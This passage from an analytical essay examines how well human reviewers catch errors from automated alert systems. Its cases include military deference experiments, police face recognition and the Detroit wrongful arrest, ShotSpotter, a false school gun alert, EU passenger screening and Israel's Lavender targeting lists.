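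Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference in two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

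When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those trials fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot agreed in the other half of the trials, and participants then almost always kept their answer, so accuracy across all trials fell about half as much. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answer about as often with a life-size humanoid as with a projection of it, and they did so in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text.

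Holbrook and colleagues' figures are shares of disagreements, so they need converting before they can be compared with the West Point study's. If participants reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they abandoned a right answer in about 42 per cent of wrong-advice trials in the laboratory and 44 per cent online. These rates are more than twice the public's 18.2 per cent in the aircraft task and about five times the cadets' 8.3 per cent.

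On the same assumption, c was about 30 per cent in the laboratory and 21 per cent online, and d was between 11 and 12 per cent in both. Reviewers who performed like this would raise precision in the watchlist example from 15 per cent to between 17 and 19 per cent. The assumption slightly understates c, because Holbrook and colleagues found that people who were right at first reversed less often than those who were wrong. The researchers also stress that the task does not copy military procedure, so these numbers do not apply to a trained analyst with a clear picture and time to study it.

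### Turning down good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report a high rate of algorithm aversion. By their count, the cadets rejected correct advice from the algorithm in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

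These figures are hard to interpret because of how Kahn and colleagues counted. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so if people had rejected correct advice in 45 per cent of all trials, they would have turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Someone who was right at first, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 45 per cent is therefore not an estimate of d, and it does not show that aversion is a bigger problem than automation bias.

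The strongest claim of algorithm aversion among serving personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on it in two experiments. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. It also reports that features explaining the system's recommendations reduced the aversion.

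Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is almost certainly the same study, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. He reports no evidence of automation bias and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

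Shereshevsky describes the comparison as one between approval rates for two sources of information. The research plan in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* likewise compares how much personnel defer to AI and to human analysts. Such a comparison does not show whether they defer too much to both. If officers approved 95 per cent of the strikes that human analysts proposed and 90 per cent of those that a machine proposed, they would show algorithm aversion in this sense while approving nearly every strike.

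A lower approval rate does not show that reviewers are using better judgement. If they distrust all of a machine's recommendations equally, they reject the same proportion of right ones as wrong ones. They approve fewer strikes, but the share of approved strikes that hit real targets stays the same. To raise that share, they have to reject a larger proportion of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones.

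According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, explanations led people to evaluate a system's recommendations more thoughtfully, and they may well have helped people to recognise sound ones. But if a system explains its wrong recommendations as persuasively as its right ones, people will approve more of both. To tell the two effects apart, researchers need to know which proposed strikes were right and report approval rates separately for right and wrong ones.

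### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from different meanings of bias. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser in their experiments, so they cannot show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. Kahn and colleagues included human advisers and found little difference. Members of the public changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time after advice from the algorithm and 11.1 per cent after advice from a human. For cadets, the figures were 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. In both studies, apparent trust in machines may largely be a willingness to take advice from anyone.

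The tasks also differed in how much people could check. In the aircraft task, participants could see the features on the screen and had a guide to them. In the robot task, the symbol had vanished, so participants could check the robot's answer only against their memory. Those who gave way to the robot had been less sure of their first answer (49 on a scale of 100) than those who did not (66). Participants in the online experiment rated the robot's ability at the task above their own on average (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), and giving way was reasonable for anyone who believed that. The higher they rated the robot relative to themselves, the more likely they were to give way.

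Time pressure alone cannot explain the gap, because the aircraft task had a strict time limit and produced less deference. Participants in the robot task saw the pictures only briefly, but could take as long as they liked to decide. A short deadline probably does the most damage when reviewers have evidence but too little time to examine it.

In both studies, people answered before they saw the advice. This lets researchers distinguish people who switched to the machine's wrong answer from those who had already made the same mistake, but it also makes participants examine the evidence for themselves. An officer who receives an alert sees the machine's answer first and, if busy, may never form a separate view. Both studies therefore probably found less deference than they would have if participants had seen the advice first.

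Higher stakes could make people more careful about relying on a machine, which fits the Israeli finding that aversion was strongest where many bystanders might die. Holbrook and colleagues reminded their participants that mistakes could kill children, yet most still changed their minds when the robot disagreed. Those who had first seen civilians were less likely to do so than those who had first seen enemies. High stakes seem to have made participants more reluctant to kill without making them distrust the machine in general. If that holds for real reviewers, c may be somewhat higher for recommendations to attack than the average figure suggests.

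People may also behave differently when they know researchers are watching. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post asked whether the Israeli personnel would have acted differently without scrutiny, given press reports of very quick approvals in Gaza. People who expect someone to study their answers have a reason to look thoughtful. They also face no consequences for overruling the machine in an experiment, whereas an officer who rejects a correct alert and lets a dangerous man go may have to explain why.

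The experiments were also short, and the advice was much less reliable than what many real reviewers see. Participants in the aircraft and robot tasks made ten or twelve decisions, with advice that was right about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. London's police report so few false alerts that an officer might work for months without seeing one and become less careful as a result.

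On this evidence, c is likely to fall as a machine improves. The rate of false alerts after review, f(1 − c), can still fall. For example, if f falls to a tenth of its value and c falls from 50 per cent to zero, the rate falls by four-fifths. All of that improvement would come from the machine, because the reviewer would no longer be catching any of its mistakes.

Experience can also make people averse to a machine's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied people who had seen an algorithm err. Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no feedback on whether the robot had been right, so nobody in their experiments could learn that it was guessing. Operators who discover after a strike or an arrest that the system was wrong may reject its next recommendations, including the correct ones, and a test without feedback cannot measure that.

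### Alerts that never come

All these estimates concern advice that a person receives. If the classifier misses a target, there is nothing for the reviewer to accept or reject, so perfect review of alerts cannot raise the hit rate above h. People may still find some of the missed targets with their own eyes. If they find a share u of them, the share of all targets found is:

h(1 − d) + (1 − h)u

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's result suggests that a machine can lower u, because people with an aid missed events that the aid did not announce. The later studies were not designed to detect this effect. Kahn and colleagues say this about their own study, in which participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot always gave an opinion.

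The omission matters most where h is low. One of the detectors in the driving-camera tests found only five of 22 trucks at night. Suppose a sentry without a detector would have spotted 11 of the 22, and the trucks the detector missed were no harder to see than the others. A sentry who used the detector and kept looking just as carefully would also find about half of the 17 it missed, for a total of 13 or 14, while one who watched only for alerts would find five.

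## Police and border alerts

People who review face matches for the police do one of two quite different jobs. In a search, an officer has a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a shop's camera, and software returns a ranked list of similar faces from a database. In live scanning, the software alerts an officer only when a passer-by's face scores above the threshold.

Someone reviewing a search sees one picture beside a list of candidates, sometimes dozens or hundreds, and some systems add a score and personal details for each. The right person may not be on the list. Someone reviewing a live alert sees a single pair of pictures and has to decide before the passer-by disappears into the crowd.

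### Picking a face from a list

The Australian passport office searches its database for people who apply for a second passport under another name, and its staff check the results. White, Dunn and colleagues copied this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). They showed participants a passport photograph with eight faces that commercial software had picked from more than a million. In half of the trials, they had replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick a face or decide that none was the applicant.

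Untrained participants were right 47.6 per cent of the time. The 24 passport officers who checked such lists in their daily work did no better, at 48.1 per cent. Because the applicant was missing from half of the lists, someone who rejected every list would have scored 50 per cent but never caught a fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who investigate suspected fraud, scored 69.1 per cent. They were as likely as the others to decide wrongly that the applicant was absent, but they picked the wrong face much less often.

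Length of service made no difference to the passport staff's scores, which ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. White and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies test people's skill at matching faces before giving them the job. They can't tell whether the examiners' skill came from training, practice or natural ability.

The test was hard because the two photographs of an adult were nearly ten years apart on average. But it was easier than the real task in one way, because only an estimated 1 in about 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. The software also predates the recent improvements in face recognition. A newer program is more likely to put the right person on the list, but when that person is not in the database, it may also list strangers who look more like the person in the photograph.

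Many systems also show the reviewer information that has nothing to do with the face. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave 149 online participants pictures from real criminal investigations, each with three lookalikes who were presumably innocent. In one task, they randomly assigned the lookalikes confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the culprit, but were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit.

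In the other task, Stewart and Kukucka attached biographies to the faces at random. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 per cent picked the man with convictions for similar crimes, 23 per cent the man who had served in the military, and 26 per cent the man who had supposedly been in prison at the time of the crime. Because the two tasks used faces of different races, the experiment can't show that a criminal record sways reviewers more than a score does. Most participants in each task identified an innocent man, 74 per cent with the scores and 57 per cent with the biographies.

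The order of search results can also influence which one an examiner chooses. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent longest on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match.

### Judging a single pair

The reviewer of a live alert has a simpler question to answer, but the alert already gives the system's answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much seeing an answer first affects people's judgments. They asked 343 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces with no time limit. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told that it came from a computer or from a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half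 of those volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

Without labels, volunteers mistook two different people for the same person 19 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent when the label was "same person" and fell to 17 per cent when it was "different people". It made no difference whether volunteers were told the labels came from a person or a computer, although more of them had said beforehand that they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers needed before they would call two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

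This effect is much smaller than the one Holbrook and colleagues found with their robot, probably because the faces stayed in view. But most of the pairs came from a standard face-matching test and would not necessarily fool a modern algorithm. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, used real errors by four commercial algorithms. They grouped the errors by the strictest threshold each would have passed, then showed the hardest cases from each group, along with some true matches, to 801 untrained reviewers who did not see the algorithm's answer.

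For both studies, the table gives c, the share of false matches that reviewers rejected; d, the share of true matches that they rejected; and the factor by which review multiplies the odds that a match is correct. A "not sure" answer counts as a rejection.

| Reviewers | c | d | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no label | 81% | 30% | 3.7 |
| Howard and colleagues, label "same person" | 75% | 28% | 2.9 |
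| Edakoth and colleagues, errors that pass only a loose threshold | 91.5% | 33% | 7.9 |
| Edakoth and colleagues, errors that pass a strict threshold | 79% | 33% | 3.2 |

The loose threshold allows a false match in about 1 in 1,000 comparisons of different people, and the strict one in about 1 in 100,000. People caught a smaller share of the errors that passed the strict threshold because only the closest lookalikes got through. Edakoth and colleagues see this as an unintended drawback of strict settings where agencies rely on human review. Even so, moving from the loose threshold to the strict one makes false matches 100 times rarer before review and, at these rates, roughly 30 to 40 times rarer after it.

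Reviewers were also nearly twice as likely to accept one algorithm's errors as another's at the strict setting, although the four algorithms had similar error rates. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies should choose software partly by whether people can catch its mistakes, which standard accuracy tests don't measure.

The high values of d come partly from the study's design. The true matches were the ones the algorithms had scored lowest, and reviewers saw only three of them alongside nine false matches. Ordinary alerts would be easier to judge, but their pictures would be worse than the study's, which were all taken in good light with the subject facing the camera.

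A person working with a good algorithm can do worse than the algorithm alone. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether they matched. They then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3 per cent of the time, and could change their own. The system's answers helped most when viewing time was shortest, but on average people were still less accurate than the system. When the system was wrong, its answer lowered their accuracy at all three viewing times. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people rejected some of the answers of a system that was never wrong.

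These results give little reason to expect that an untrained person with only the two pictures will improve on a good system, though overall accuracy is not all that matters, since a false match may do far more harm than a missed one. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 study, explains that to improve on the system, people would have to correct its errors and defer to it when they are wrong themselves. It concludes that people in the few earlier experiments fell well short of this.

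A second reviewer is less of a check if they know what the first one decided. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, a 2025 study, people's judgements moved towards the decision of a fictional expert who had supposedly looked first, and those who were good with faces moved as much as anyone else. At British ports, the immigration officer hears about an alert only if a police officer thinks the faces match, so the immigration officer already knows the police officer's decision.

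### Live alerts on the street

The best independent field study of live scanning is Fussey and Murray's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The two University of Essex researchers observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten early trials and recorded the outcome of all 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the software had correctly identified eight of the 22 and misidentified 14.

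If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the operators caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, which puts c at about 53 per cent. Their review would then have raised precision from 21 per cent (8 of 38, excluding four people who were never identified) to 36 per cent (8 of 22). Nobody checked the 16, so some may have been wanted people the operators let go. Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene" among the officers, who tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, though most of the people they stopped were innocent.

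Recent figures for London are very different. After a court victory in 2026, the Metropolitan Police announced that live facial recognition had led to more than 2,100 arrests in total, with 12 false alerts in the previous year. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that ten people were wrongly flagged in the 12 months to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six. The force reported that no false alert had led to an arrest.

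If the officers let all four go because they saw that the faces did not match, c was 40 per cent. If some of the four slipped away, it was lower. With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12 and 74 per cent, so these figures do not show that London's reviewers have become better at catching errors since 2019. The share of alerts that are false has fallen from around four in five to fewer than one in a hundred, and the software, the cameras and the thresholds must account for nearly all of that.

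Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, according to BBC News, in a city where about one resident in seven is black. Who is on the watchlist and who is on the streets where the vans park could explain some of the difference. But a single threshold that produces more false alarms for black faces would also lead to this pattern, and the reviewers did not remove the disparity.

London's officers now get little practice at catching false alerts. Police ran fixed cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations, one every 35 minutes.

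In New Orleans, facial recognition alerts went straight to police officers' phones, leaving any check to an officer who was already looking for the person. Project NOLA, a private non-profit organisation, runs more than 200 cameras there with facial recognition and compares passers-by with a list of more than 30,000 people. When the software found a possible match, an app sent officers the person's name and current location, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. City rules allowed police to use face recognition in investigations of violent crime, but a human operator had to check a match before anyone acted on it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

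Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025) reports that New Orleans police had used the network for at least two years when they paused it in April 2025, after questions from The Washington Post. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote in 2026 that emails released to an activist suggest the alerts continued after the pause was announced. No one has published a count of false alerts for New Orleans, so its results can't be compared with London's.

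### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft, after a face recognition search wrongly matched him. This is the best-documented failure of human review, because Williams's lawsuit against the city and the reporting on it show what evidence each person had between the search and the arrest.

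An investigator for the shop's security contractor watched the camera footage and sent the police a copy. In March 2019 an examiner at the Michigan State Police took a dim still from it and searched a database of about 49 million photographs, many from driving licences. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on the list of results. The examiner compared the features, judged him the most likely candidate and sent his name to Detroit. The Australian passport officers were right about half of the time on the same task, with much better pictures.

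The report to Detroit carried a warning that it was a lead, not a positive identification or grounds for an arrest, so the detective needed other evidence. He put the licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the security contractor's investigator, who picked Williams, but he did not look into where Williams had been on the day of the theft. The investigator had not been in the shop at the time and knew the thief only from the footage.

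Her choice added almost no independent confirmation. The software had found Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and someone who knew the thief only from that video was likely to pick the same face, whether or not Williams was guilty. A shop assistant who had spoken to the thief might have noticed a difference in height, voice or build.

A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved an arrest warrant. According to the lawsuit, the detective's request gave them a summary that left out how poor the picture was and that the witness had not seen the theft.

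In January 2020 police handcuffed Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they could see that it was not him. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong, but they did not release him until that evening. Prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later, and he settled with the city in 2024.

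The check that worked, comparing the picture with the man himself, came only after the arrest. In London, officers make that comparison during the stop, but it can still fail. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else.

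No American agency publishes a count of wrongful arrests after face searches. The Washington Post had found eight by January 2025. In April 2025, New York police arrested a man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described, which brings the known total to at least nine. The true number is probably higher, because defendants often never learn that a face search led the police to them. The Post also obtained records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a face match, without independent evidence linking them to the crime.

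The ACLU cites the case of Randal Reid, which differed somewhat from the Detroit pattern. Police in Georgia arrested him in 2022 over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. In most of the cases, though, an officer could have ruled the suspect out with an ordinary inquiry, such as asking about an alibi or comparing heights.

Training might help, but few users get it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies. The review found that only 5 per cent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

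### Gunshot alerts

The human reviewers for ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, work for SoundThinking, the company that makes and sells it. Software analyzes sound from microphones mounted around a city, picks out bangs that could be gunfire and estimates where they came from. The reviewers, whom the company calls "acoustic experts" (quoted by the digital rights group EFF, 2021), then listen to the recording and decide, usually within about a minute, whether to alert the police.

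According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the police responded to 50,176 confirmed alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 9.1 per cent of all the alerts, or 10.9 per cent of those with a recorded outcome. WBEZ (2024) reported that an earlier study by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group at Northwestern University, had found that nearly 86 per cent of police deployments to such alerts led to no formal report of any crime.

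Neither figure measures the precision of the alerts. Someone can fire a gun and drive off, and officers who arrive minutes later may find no casings, witnesses or victims. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also objects that the inspectors audited how the police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that they acknowledged gaps in the data. But the company's claim of 97 per cent accuracy is no more reliable, because it counts only the errors that police clients report. If officers find nothing and don't complain, the alert counts as correct.

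All 50,176 alerts had already passed the company's reviewers. Calculating c requires knowing how many sounds the reviewers rejected and how many of those were gunfire, and the company does not publish either number. Reviewers can also label a sound as gunfire when the software has classified it as something else. Lawyers for a Chicago man charged with murder found that the software had classified the sound in his case as a firework before an employee relabelled it as a gunshot. He spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the charge for lack of evidence. SoundThinking denied altering evidence to suit the police.

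A reviewer in this position creates an alert that the machine would not have raised. In the filter model, people can only remove alerts, so the model does not account for this. If reviewers can also add alerts, review may increase the number of innocent people the police stop.

Alerts also affected people they weren't about. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Chicago Police Departments Use ShotSpotter Technology* found that the system had changed how some officers perceived and treated people in areas with frequent alerts. An officer who expects gunfire on a street may be quicker to search whoever is standing there, and a reviewer who judges recordings one at a time can't correct for that.

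### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

In Baltimore County, Maryland, a reviewer correctly assessed a gun alert, but armed police still came. The county's schools use Omnilert, software that searches images from about 7,000 school cameras for anything resembling a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) describes the intended procedure, in which trained safety staff immediately review each alert and either validate or cancel it. They call the police only if they validate it, and a cancelled alert requires no further action.

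On 20 October 2025 the software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School. District records summarised by Particle News put the alert at 7:04 p.m. and the cancellation no later than 7:06. But the school's administrators had also received the alert, and the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17. The officer called for support, and police arrived at about 7:23. They pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him.

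The safety staff had taken at most two minutes to review the alert. In the model's terms, c was 100 per cent for this alert, but rejecting it had no effect because people who could act on it had received it before anyone reviewed it. The cancellation did not reach the principal in 11 minutes. If the software had sent alerts only to the safety staff until they had decided, the principal would not have received this one or reported it.

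The officers who came might also have stopped the chain of events. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes police video in which they doubted the alert, but only after they had detained Allen. An officer sent to a report of a gun has strong reasons to secure the person before looking at the evidence, so a human check left until then happens with the person held at gunpoint.

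The school system and the company said the software had worked as designed. The Baltimore Banner reports that a state inspector general for education found no sign of bias and called for more training. The inspector general attributed the alert to the movement of Allen's hand, not to the bag. The school system promised yearly retraining and clearer instructions for alerts outside school hours.

A few weeks later, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, where officers moved students and searched the building without finding a weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. If staff followed the procedure that time, a reviewer had looked at the picture and validated it. An unsure reviewer who is thinking of school shootings has a strong reason to validate a picture, because the harm of missing a gun (B) is enormous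 and the harm of a false alarm seems small from a distant office, although it was not small for Allen.

### Passenger records

In European border screening, human reviewers remove most alerts. Airlines give each EU country the booking records of passengers on flights into and out of the Union, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage. A national office called a passenger information unit automatically compares these records with police databases and suspicious travel patterns. *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires a person to review each match individually before the unit passes it to the police or customs.

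The European Commission (2020) reviewed the system after its first years. In 2019, automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers for further examination. The units reviewed these cases manually and passed on 0.11 per cent of passengers, discarding about four out of five of those flagged. The Commission took the small share passed on as a sign that the system identifies high-risk travellers without burdening the rest (summarised in eucrim's *Commission*).

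These reviewers rejected 81 per cent of alerts, compared with 38 per cent for London's operators in the trials that Fussey and Murray watched. That alone doesn't make them better, since rejecting alerts at random could produce the same figure. If they discarded no genuine suspects, c was at least 81 per cent. The Commission's two percentages don't show whether they did, or how many of the 110 turned out to be of interest to the police. Some discarded matches may have been accurate, because the directive asks reviewers to decide whether the authorities need to act, not only whether the computer found the right person.

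The review probably did better than discarding matches at random. A passenger record may give little more than a name, so a match with a police database will often be someone else with the same name. A reviewer can look up a date of birth or passport number that the computer did not have. Airlines also send the records between 24 and 48 hours before departure, and again when the gate closes. A reviewer can therefore spend an hour on a doubtful match, whereas White and colleagues gave their passport officers 18 seconds. In most cases the passenger never learns that the computer flagged them.

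## Target lists in war

Armed forces also use software to list people and places as possible targets, drawing on large stores of data. Reviewers can consult intelligence files, much as European officials can with passenger records, and some reviews take hours. Commanders decide how much time reviewers get, and an error the reviewers miss can lead to an air strike.

### From data to an approved strike

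A military decision-support system starts by linking records from different sources that concern the same person or place, a step called data fusion. In Israel, the spy agency Mossad and the army's signals intelligence branch, Unit 8200, built a single database for all military intelligence, known as "the pool". Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by NZ Herald, gives the most detailed account of how analysts use it.

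Software searches the combined data for patterns, ranks what it finds, and lists the highest-ranked people or places as possible targets. One Israeli algorithm searched thousands of satellite pictures for a type of fabric that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, used to cover the ground where it had buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

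People perform the remaining steps. Before the war in Gaza, Israeli analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then checked that attacking it would be lawful before it entered the "target bank". Before a strike, staff choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it would harm, and a commander approves or rejects the attack. In American practice, the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the attack, according to *The Triage Trap* by Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist.

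Each person in this sequence depends on what the previous one passed on. Talbert describes a "triage trap", in which software shows a commander one building and filters out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or refuse. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the alternatives are still visible. In a training exercise he took part in, software watching hotel cameras missed a man who left by a side door with his head lowered, and moved that camera's pictures down the list. An analyst found him by rewinding the video and recognising his uneven walk, but only after another sensor had suggested he was gone.

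Commanders may also not know where a target nomination came from. A former senior Israeli officer told the Post that reports to the top did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human analysts. A commander who distrusted the software could not have told from those reports which findings to doubt.

### Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?"

Public knowledge of Israel's target lists comes largely from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. It rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used the software. They described three systems: Gospel, which marks buildings; Lavender, which marks people; and "Where's Daddy?", which tracks listed people and alerts a targeting officer when one enters his family home.

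Lavender, the officers said, gives nearly every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants, based on how closely their data resemble those of known militants. Four of the officers said that it had marked some 37,000 people, most of them as junior members. This is the number of people listed, not the number attacked. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed all the time with the threshold.

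According to the officers, the army let staff adopt the lists without further checks about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had first examined a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Because the sample came only from people on the list, this figure is an estimate of precision, the share of listed people who were correctly identified. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them had no such affiliation, a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 600 among Gaza's 2.3 million people.

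Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser test than membership of its military wing. An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a rescue worker on the list as correctly identified. The officers said Lavender also marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

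The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian, which had received the officers' testimony from +972 before publication, that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

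The denial that prediction is used is hard to reconcile with other evidence. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's artificial intelligence centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with Lavender also told the Post that it scored individuals.

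The statement about independent examination concerns the rules, while the officers described what their units did. *Expedient or Reckless?*, an analysis by the war crimes researcher Elliott, reconciles the two accounts this way, as does the comparison below.

| Step | Israeli military's account | What soldiers reported about the early war |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Analysts cross-reference intelligence in a database | Lavender rated people, and staff listed those above a threshold |
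| Check on the person | An analyst verifies each target independently | From a full review down to a check that the target was male |
| Finding the person | No description in the reply to The Guardian | "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when he came home |
| Civilian harm | Staff assess each strike individually | Fixed limits for junior militants |
| Approval | A commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage | Permission followed if the strike stayed within the limit |

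RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully test the reports without access to the systems, which the army has not granted.

### Twenty seconds for a name

The investigation's best-known figure is that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target. +972's summary describes this as the time before they authorised a bombing, but B.'s account is narrower. He spent 20 seconds "at this stage", usually listening to a voice to check that the marked person was a man, because Hamas has no women in its military wing. Permission to bomb was then "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20 seconds were therefore spent checking a name on a list, and other staff still had to locate the man, choose a bomb and estimate who else would die.

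Those later steps did not re-examine whether he was a militant. By B.'s account, people spent only 20 seconds in total on that question after Lavender had marked a man. In the filter model, the 20-second check rejects only wrongly listed women, so c is the share of wrongly listed people who were women. B. said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the check could catch none of those.

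The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Their accounts of how long it took to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender ranged from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

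Kahn and colleagues, whose cadet experiment found some resistance to bad advice, write in a footnote that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite only the Post for this. The range the Post reported contradicts a general claim about seconds, but it also reported unchecked names, which supports the officers' claim that such cases occurred. The point about commanders is also compatible with +972's reporting, in which sources said their superiors had told them to treat the list almost as an order.

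B. could describe his own unit's work, but not how carefully others checked targets. The former senior leaders who spoke to the Post could compare the rules before and after October 2023, though most of the Post's sources were anonymous too. The army has records that could settle the question, but its reply to The Guardian gives no review times.

The officers +972 interviewed also disagree about dates. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Others said Lavender's lists were approved about two weeks into the war, and one said everyone on them was added to the tracking software only some weeks later. Multiplying 37,000 names by 20 seconds therefore does not show how the army approved its strikes.

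B. partly defended the method because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief may well lead a reviewer to approve too many targets, and in that case giving the same reviewer more time adds less protection than one might expect.

### How many reviewers a list needs

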